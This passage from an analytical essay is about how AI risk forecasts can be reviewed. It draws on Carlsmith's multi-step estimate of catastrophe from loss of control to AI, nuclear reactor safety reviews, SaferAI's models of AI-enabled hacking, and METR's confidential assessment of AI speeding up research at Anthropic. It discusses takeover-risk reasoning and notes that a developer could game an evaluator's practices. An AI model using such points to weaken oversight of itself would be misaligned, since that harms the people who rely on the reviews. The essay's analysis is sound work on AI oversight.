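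The superforecasters' overall 1% is five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their six medians. This gap could arise even if every forecaster was consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 10% and 90%, another gives 90% and 10%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying these gives 1%. But the three people's own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. A reviewer therefore needs everyone's individual answers to tell whether anyone was inconsistent.

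Some of the disagreement is about values, because whether losing power to AI would ruin the future depends on what makes a future good. Carlsmith noted that readers could substitute their own definition of catastrophe. Without the sixth statement, which depends on that judgment, Carlsmith's numbers give a 5.4% chance that humanity loses power, and the superforecasters' medians give 0.5%. Evidence about AI could narrow that tenfold gap.

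### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Soares and Kokotajlo both worried that splitting the argument into steps makes the final probability too low, a problem that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is reluctance to give high probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't give a six-step argument more than 53%, or a ten-step argument more than 35%, however strong it is.

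People may also fail to take the earlier steps into account. Suppose that making AI safe is equally likely to turn out hard or easy, and that developers rely on three safeguards. Each fails with a probability of 80% if the problem is hard and 10% if it is easy. Beforehand, each has a 45% chance of failing, and multiplying 45% by itself three times gives 9%. But the true chance that all three fail is

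½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

The first failure suggests that the problem is hard, so the chance of the second rises to 72%. After two failures, the chance of the third is 79%. A forecaster who uses 45% for each will underestimate the risk of all three failures by almost two-thirds. Carlsmith made some adjustment of this kind, judging trillion-dollar damage much more likely if the second and third statements were true.

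Soares preferred a shorter argument, with an 85% chance of powerful AI by 2070, a 95% chance that alignment would then be difficult, and a 95% chance that catastrophe would follow, which multiply to about 77%. Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Lifland had a similar complaint and wanted forecasters to ask how the world could reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, not only how it might avoid one disaster.

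Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The extra 21 points could reflect catastrophes outside the six statements, or doubt that multiplying the six gives the right answer. Both are legitimate reasons to adjust the estimate, but a reviewer would want to know how much each contributed.

Carlsmith replied that a single direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many steps. Carlsmith also tried a version with three statements, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. The agreement between the two results is weak evidence, because Carlsmith chose both sets of numbers and was trying to keep them consistent. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise removed much bias.

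A researcher could measure the bias by randomly assigning forecasters three, six or twelve statements that together describe the same catastrophe. If the average overall probability fell as the number of statements rose, the size of the fall would show how much to correct for. Good Judgment did something simpler and asked its superforecasters whether a direct estimate would have differed from their multiplied one.

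### False precision

Long chains can also make guesses look like measurements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this and other problems. Participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when data were so poor, because a more complex model can look more accurate while depending on more unsupported assumptions.

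Carlsmith argued that numbers are better than phrases such as "significant risk", because such phrases leave people unable to tell whether they disagree. That seems right. Without numbers, Wallace and the engineer would both have called the risk small, and nobody could have worked out how differently they would react to faster progress. But the argument applies to rough numbers, and a reader who remembers "5%" without the range of 1% to 40% has been misled.

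Very low totals are especially sensitive to small allowances for error. If Thorstad allowed just a 1% chance that Carlsmith's numbers were right, the total would rise from 0.00002% to about 0.05%, over 2,000 times as high. Nearly all of the new total would come from that 1% rather than from Thorstad's own six probabilities. The same allowance would barely change an estimate as high as Soares's. A reviewer should therefore ask anyone with a tiny total how likely their whole line of reasoning is to be wrong, though this doesn't mean that every far-fetched danger deserves a 1% probability.

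### How reviewers handled reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers faced these problems in the 1970s, when the US government tried to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting. Commercial plants of the usual American type had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melting. An official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

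The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in October 1975, used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces it back to possible causes. If an accident requires two valves to fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, which is correct only if one failure doesn't make the other more likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

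After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California. They included past critics and defenders of the study as well as people new to the dispute. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that it greatly understated the uncertainty. They thought its margin of error, a factor of five, was too small, but had no better figure to offer.

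Their clearest example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which have to slide into the core to shut a reactor down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, they fail together once in a million. The analysts had simply taken the geometric mean of the two:

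√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues found no good reason to choose either average, and called the lower figure absurd because it ignored shared causes altogether. They preferred to report a range when the data couldn't support a single number. They also cited an NRC staff estimate, based on 659 reactor-years of experience, that the emergency shutdown system was four to five times more likely to fail than the study had calculated.

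Other errors made the risk look too high. For example, the study gave little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the errors in the two directions cancelled out. Lewis told the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, probably agreed that it understated its uncertainty. The electricity industry's research institute disagreed about the direction of the error, arguing in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study had most likely overstated the risk and, at worst, had understated it by less than a factor of four.

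Lewis and colleagues also asked whether the analysts had missed any important route to a meltdown. They concluded that no list of routes can be proven complete, so analysts should show that whatever they left out probably adds little to the risk. They weren't convinced that the study had shown this for fires, earthquakes or accidents that people start. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that the risk was far below what experience had established.

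The NRC accepted the findings. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and declared the overall risk figure unreliable. Staff could still use the method to compare accident routes, but they had to attach the review to any copy of the study they sent out. Two months later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's list of accident routes had been more useful than its overall risk figure, because the study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. The reviewers had criticised the NRC for giving these too little priority.

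The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also promised better peer review, because the original study had been so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check it. When the commission updated the study in the late 1980s, it formed a special committee to examine the new methods and conclusions.

AI forecasters can use the same method, but they have less experience on which to base their estimates. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert guesses for individual steps if the experts had experience of similar events, much as experienced bettors set good odds on horses. They advised extra caution where nobody had any experience, which is the case for most of the steps in Carlsmith's argument.

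### Risk models for AI misuse

Misuse of AI for hacking is easier to model than a loss of control, because criminals already attack computers and victims report some of the damage. The research organisation SaferAI has built the most developed models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the approach, and Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it. It works roughly like this:

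1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. Split each attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
3. Use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI.
4. Ask experts how much an AI with a given score on hacking benchmarks would change each number.
5. Turn the answers into probability distributions and run many simulations to get a range for the yearly damage.

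In simplified form, the calculation for each scenario is

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per successful attack

If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the damage would roughly double. Barrett and colleagues found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by letting them attack more often or allowing less skilled people to take part. A defender can use knowledge of how AI raises the risk of each type of attack even if the damage figure is wrong.

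Experts supply many of the numbers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends using their estimates as a starting point until better evidence arrives. SaferAI has also tried using language models as simulated experts, which is much cheaper. Jackson and colleagues describe evidence that the models' estimates can correlate closely with human ones. But the correlation could be perfect even if an AI's estimates were always ten times too high. It is also somewhat circular to rely on AI to judge how dangerous AI is.

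Most current models repeat the control-rod mistake to some degree by treating their inputs as independent. An AI that writes good malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so the steps of an attack tend to become easier together. Modelling these links takes a lot of extra work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. The network handles the links properly, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to guess most of them.

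Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, focus on finding dangers that other analysts might miss. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the AI to possible harms, and backward from harms to their possible causes. They then assign each risk to a band instead of calculating an exact probability, and write down their assumptions. Bands suit the poor data, though two teams could still put the same risk in different bands.

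None of these models has passed a test against catastrophic outcomes. Jackson and colleagues, who include several modellers from SaferAI, acknowledge this and suggest testing one part of a model at a time. For example, researchers could randomly give some novice hackers access to an AI, measure how much more often they complete a task than those without it, and compare the difference with the model's estimate for that step. They could also check the estimates of risk without AI against past incidents, but reports of the damage vary widely, and this baseline will get harder to measure as more attackers use AI.

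Even a model that passed these tests might cover only some of the danger. Participants at the workshop thought many current estimates were lower bounds, because modellers can include only a few scenarios. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to build first, but it can't show that an AI is safe enough to release.

Independent checking has barely begun. Murray and colleagues thank about 20 outside advisers and reviewers, and state that their help doesn't imply endorsement. No outside team appears to have rebuilt the cyber models and published the results. Jackson and colleagues call the Wisakanto method robust, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. The workshop's view was that an organisation shouldn't audit a model it helped to build.

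### What a reviewer could approve

Reviewers can find definite faults in a model even when there are no outcomes to check it against. They can show that a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, or that the model treats connected failures as independent. They can add a missing route to disaster, although they can never prove that the list is complete. They can also insist that the final range include the uncertainty in each step. Failure to do this was the main fault that Lewis's group found in the reactor study.

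A reviewer of Carlsmith's report could confirm that its six probabilities multiply to 5%, that this total leaves out some kinds of catastrophe, and that Carlsmith's own low and high inputs give about 1% to 40%. The reviewer could not certify that 5%, or the later figure of more than 10%, is correct. Twelve more reviews wouldn't settle which figure is right either, since the estimates in the first twelve ranged from almost zero to over 77%.

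A funder could still use the estimate by checking whether its decision would change within the range. If a research programme is worth paying for at a 1% risk, the funder doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 30%. If a policy makes sense only above 10%, its supporters should admit they are relying on a judgement that no reviewer can verify.

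## Reviewing models that rest on confidential data

Outsiders found the errors in the *AI 2027* timelines forecast because they could read its code. AI companies keep most of their data on the speed of their own research private, so forecasts that use it need a different kind of check. Since the 1990s, Florida has dealt with a similar problem by reviewing the private models that insurers use to price hurricane risk.

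### How Florida reviews hurricane models

Home insurers in Florida need to estimate how much hurricane damage to expect in an average year. Past claims are a poor guide because one severe storm can cost more than decades of mild ones, so insurers pay modelling companies to simulate thousands of years of storms and estimate the damage to different kinds of buildings. These estimates help determine homeowners' premiums, but the modelling companies treat much of the code and data as trade secrets.

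Florida created its Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew. A state agency houses the Commission, but the law requires its experts to exercise their powers independently, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Report of Activities as of December 31, 2011* (2011). Insurers may use only models that the Commission has accepted when they file their rates, as Insurer Brain's *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* explains. A review goes roughly like this:

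1. The Commission publishes its standards, which cover meteorology, engineering, statistics, actuarial work and computing. It revises them every odd-numbered year.
2. The modelling company explains in a written submission how its model meets each standard, and includes the results of tests that the Commission requires.
3. A professional team of specialists in those fields visits the company's offices, where it can inspect code and data that the company won't publish.
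4. The company presents its model to the Commission. Members close the meeting to the public while they discuss trade secrets.
5. The Commission votes in public. A model has to meet every standard to be acceptable.

A major change to a model leads to another full review. In 2003, the modelling company RMS passed all 48 standards a few months after upgrading its hurricane model (Claims Journal, 2003).

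The required tests include sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis. The company varies several features of a storm together, such as its central pressure, size and forward speed, and reports which features change the losses most and which contribute most to the uncertainty. These can differ, because a feature with a large effect adds little uncertainty if meteorologists know its value well. Such tests suit a secret model because outsiders can learn how it behaves without seeing its inner workings.

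The public can also see some of what the professional team found. For the 2008 round, the Commission released the team's on-site reports along with the companies' presentations, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Meeting Report* (2008). The modelling companies can comment on the standards but don't control them. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007) reports that in 2007 the Commission rejected nearly all the changes the companies suggested.

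This kind of review is inexpensive. In its first 12 years, the Commission arranged 52 on-site reviews of eight models and spent a little over $4 million in total.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology accepts models that meet its standards, but two accepted models can still estimate different losses for the same house. The Commission can also run short of expertise. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) shows vacancies for experts in statistics, meteorology and insurance finance. The professional team can supply some of the missing expertise, but its members don't vote.

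The modelling companies put up with the inspections because they would otherwise lose the Florida market. An AI company that refuses to open its records to a reviewer loses nothing comparable.

### When a bank can't see the code

Banks have less power over model vendors than Florida does. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still advises banks to validate the product or have an outsider do it. A bank should find out what it can about the model's design, the data used to develop it and its past performance.

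The 2011 guidance was more specific about hidden code. It suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking, which means comparing a model's results with those of another model. A lender could raise every borrower's income by 10% and see whether the predicted losses fall, or run the same thousand borrowers' data through two vendors' models.

Readers of an estimate built on an AI company's records need someone to look at those records for them, because they usually can't change an input and no other company's records could be used to answer the same question. A bank that gets poor answers, by contrast, can buy a different model.

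### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did such a review at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The staff interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Donations fund METR's work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

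Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, surveys, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. This was more than METR expected, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR never asked to try the unreleased models.

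METR alone chose the methods and wrote the conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted text and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions against leaks. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes. A company has more reason to open its records to a reviewer who takes such precautions.

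### How METR got its estimate

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. Its main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks by giving each AI an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

An AI whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Fitting all the results together lets researchers compare the abilities of two AIs even if they took different tests.

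METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. METR dated unreleased models from when most employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as released ones.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each AI's score, not the choice of which AIs to include or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

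The scale matters because ability has no natural unit. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 15 points in one year and 29 in the next, or 1.9 times as many. If each point near the top of the scale represented a fifth less real progress than a point lower down, the 29 points would equal about 23 of the lower ones, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. If the ratio were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

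Including models from all developers also lowered the estimate, to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too large. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the models' scores may be a poor guide to its progress. The true figure is more likely to be near 1.4 if the first explanation is right, but could still be 1.9 if the second is.

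Most of the METR team concluded that the true rate had about doubled for well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can grade, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR based this judgement on the benchmarks and on other evidence it had seen inside Anthropic. The 1.9 estimate is the part of the case that METR could publish, so its confidence interval doesn't measure METR's overall uncertainty.

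Readers could at least experiment with the published chart. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw several versions, including one with only public models and one with only the largest model family at each date. dprkay thought the data also fitted a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This is lower than METR's figure but still implies a substantial acceleration.

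Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could believe that Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying pace had not changed. The later, unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later acceleration look larger.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

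METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, though, as Tadepalli objected, computing power for experiments could still explain it. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's own staff had no agreed figure.

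The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees reported on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right because programmers in its 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI helped.

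Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tested whether such a large speed-up could fit with only a doubling in overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If algorithms used to provide between half and two-thirds of it and nothing else changes, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times.
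2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' work. That work must therefore increase 4- to 9-fold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase needed today is larger still, perhaps 10-fold.

Cotra was struck by how close this was to the 12-fold speed-up in the polls. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. If the true acceleration is 1.3-fold, the first two steps require researchers' work to rise only about 2- to 2.6-fold. The employees' 12-fold estimate would then be far too high, and an error that large is quite possible because they answered the poll with emoji.

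Anthropic's progress may have sped up for a reason other than help from AI. In response to METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared Anthropic with OpenAI on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short comments begun that year. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, perhaps because the same training methods took effect later there.

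METR's view of late 2025 is easily compatible with this. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then. Cotra argues that keeping up the faster pace requires ever more help from AI, because discoveries get harder. But OpenAI apparently kept up its faster pace after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research. METR saw internal figures on the training methods in question and still gave AI most of the credit. Those figures might settle the disagreement, but readers can't see them.

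### What the redactions hide

Anthropic said it had redacted most of METR's best evidence to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

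METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It told readers they would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal. It also published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the redacted evidence hard even to describe without revealing it.

| METR's finding | What readers can examine | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising 1.9 times as fast | METR's chart | The unreleased models, to repeat the tests |
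| Growth in training compute is not the cause | Rough outside estimates of computing power | Anthropic's own records |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Some staff remarks and informal polls | METR's main reasons, which Cotra reports are redacted |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration in the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz reports is redacted |

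The findings that matter most for forecasting are the hardest to check. A takeoff model depends on how much AI adds to research and whether some obstacle will soon slow progress, and on both questions readers must rely almost entirely on METR's statements. Several forecasters, including Davidson, still changed their forecast dates because of those statements.

There are some reasons to trust METR. It takes no fee, it reported its internal disagreement, and it published results that weaken its headline finding, such as the 1.4. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the confidential evidence apparently changed some minds. But METR could analyse only what Anthropic chose to show it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress might please investors as much as it would worry regulators. After an earlier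 review, METR acknowledged that a determined developer could game its practices.

METR warned that much of the evidence it saw also had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A second team with the same access might reasonably have said 40% instead of 80%.

Anthropic has asked for similar trust when arguing for the opposite conclusion. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for the large gains in Claude Mythos Preview, which the company confidently credited to human research and not to AI. Anthropic said interviews with the people involved were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, and it gave outside reviewers more detail. Its explanation may well be true, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at first, but the public can't verify either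 account.

This kind of work can be done without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. But evidence about how to speed up AI research is probably more valuable to competitors than the evidence in METR's report, so Anthropic's concern has some basis.

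Florida's procedure suggests some improvements that would respect that concern. METR and Anthropic could agree on a list of sensitivity tests before the work starts, and publish the results even if the inputs stay secret. One test could recalculate AI's share of the acceleration assuming that new staff and experimental computing power contributed twice as much as METR thinks. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the answer. Anthropic could also give a second team the same records and let it reach its own figure before seeing METR's. It could set a date for lifting each redaction, since most research secrets lose their value within a few years.

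These would still be voluntary. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Unlike METR, legislators could compel disclosure, but they would need technical staff to understand the assessment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed how Anthropic presents such evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

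Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. A larger gap in Anthropic's argument was that it left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

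METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted it because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. The lack of reports is weak evidence about work inside AI companies, which might not disclose such automation, but stronger evidence about the many fields in which outside customers were using the model.

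Anthropic agreed to revise the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument still relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. This limits the approval, since a reader can't tell whether the secrecy was necessary.

In August, Anthropic's next report rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security writer, judged that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before, because the company's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic stated publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

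The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. As Cotra summarises the policy, Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

METR could read a private version of the August report, which was less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", and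 judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

METR's own analyses of this acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can measure it well enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The ratio also depends on the baseline: Anthropic's fastest sustained earlier rate may be higher than the average METR used, and using it would then make the ratio smaller. If other causes account for 20% of a doubling, someone also has to decide whether AI's share alone must reach two. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but METR's November review found only that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it.

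METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning about the pace of research, and a company can reach it before its models could cause a disaster. But a reader who sees only the word "low" would miss the warning. A reviewer without the private version would probably have missed it too, since the important difference was between Anthropic's public wording and its internal estimate.

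Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to protect the company's mission, can request an external review of a risk report but had not requested one for the August report. A request from the trust would give a reviewer some standing independent of the managers under review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers who work from confidential data also need employees to speak to them freely. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

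All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

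The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden. OpenAI may also have applied its rules more strictly because it disliked what the researchers were saying. To judge, an outsider would need to see the rules, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

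Whatever happened, other employees may now think twice before answering an evaluator's questions. Chan and Huamani noted that in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported the idea of giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Such access is much less useful if the people who understand the data are afraid to explain it. Before a review starts, the company and the evaluator should agree in writing on who may talk to whom, what they may share and who decides unclear cases. The company should guarantee that it won't punish employees for talking to evaluators within the terms of that agreement.

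## Whether review changes decisions in finance, climate policy and government

A reviewer with full access to a model may still have no influence on what people do with it. A review can change the model, its forecast, the decision that follows, or the result of that decision. After a bank corrects a loan model, anyone with the code can compare the two versions and their forecasts. It is harder to show that the bank made different loans because of the review, since nobody knows which loans it would have made otherwise. It is harder still to show that the bank lost less money as a result, because losses also depend on the economy.

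A review that changes a model doesn't always change the decisions based on it. A bank, for example, can correct its model and carry on lending as before. A minister can also change a decision after learning how uncertain a forecast is, even if the forecast itself stays the same.

### The Bernanke review of the Bank of England

UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's forecasts. The Bank's governing body, the Court, commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke in summer 2023, and he made 12 recommendations in April 2024. The Bank of England (2024) responded the same day, committing to act on all 12, update the Court regularly and publish its plans by the end of the year.

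In November, Clare Lombardelli called the review hard-hitting and announced plans for the largest reform of the Bank's monetary policy process since 1997 (*Managing the present, shaping the future*, Lombardelli 2024). As the deputy governor in charge of monetary policy, she had the power to carry them out.

Two later accounts describe what the Bank had done since. Bank officials wrote *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025), and Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, wrote *Central reservations* (2026).

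| Bernanke's recommendation | What the Bank had done |
|---|---|
| Modernise the software for handling data | Work continues; the Bank had started in early 2023, before the review |
| Replace or thoroughly revise COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model | Unfinished in June 2026 |
| Have staff explain large forecast errors | First report in January 2026 |
| Use and publish alternative scenarios | Trial in committee in November 2024; now a regular part of the process |
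| Put less emphasis on the central forecast | Left it out in April 2026, but brought it back by July |
| Abolish the fan charts | Kept them "for now" in October 2025, but stopped adjusting them by judgement |

The Bank was quicker to change what it published than to rebuild its models. Taylor described the changes in communication as more visible and the rebuilding as slower and more important. In the November 2024 trial, staff could produce only rough simulations because the Bank's old software wasn't designed to run a central forecast and full scenarios at the same time.

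The clearest change in a forecast came in April 2026, after war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast, which it had last done at the start of the pandemic. Taylor later worked out what the usual method would have produced, and the result fell between the two milder scenarios, so a central forecast would have given readers much the same information about the most likely path. The scenarios mainly added a third case, in which energy prices were so high that traders saw only about a 5% chance of them going higher. By July, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again contained a central projection, alongside scenarios.

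It is much less clear whether the review changed any interest rate. In November 2026 the committee voted 8–1 to raise the rate to 4%. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month explains the decision through two main judgements, one about inflationary pressure and one about what would determine later rates. Bernanke wanted this kind of explanation, but the committee might well have chosen 4% under the old system too. In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of economists' reactions, Aikman and Barwell quote one economist who thought that, during the earlier inflation, the committee's judgements about the economy would have driven its decisions however the Bank presented its forecasts.

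There is also no evidence yet of better results. From February 2025 to February 2026, inflation was repeatedly lower and unemployment higher than the Bank had forecast. Taylor partly blames the Bank's assumption that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. After the energy shock, inflation in April 2026 was 2.8%, compared with the 2% forecast in February. Almost all of that gap came from energy prices, so it isn't evidence for or against the reforms. The reforms can't be fairly tested until the Bank has rebuilt its models and used them for several years.

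Bernanke may also have missed part of the problem. *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026) argues that the Bank reacted too slowly to its own errors. When several forecasts in a row are too low by a growing amount, the errors are evidence that the trend has changed, and forecasters can use them to estimate the new trend.

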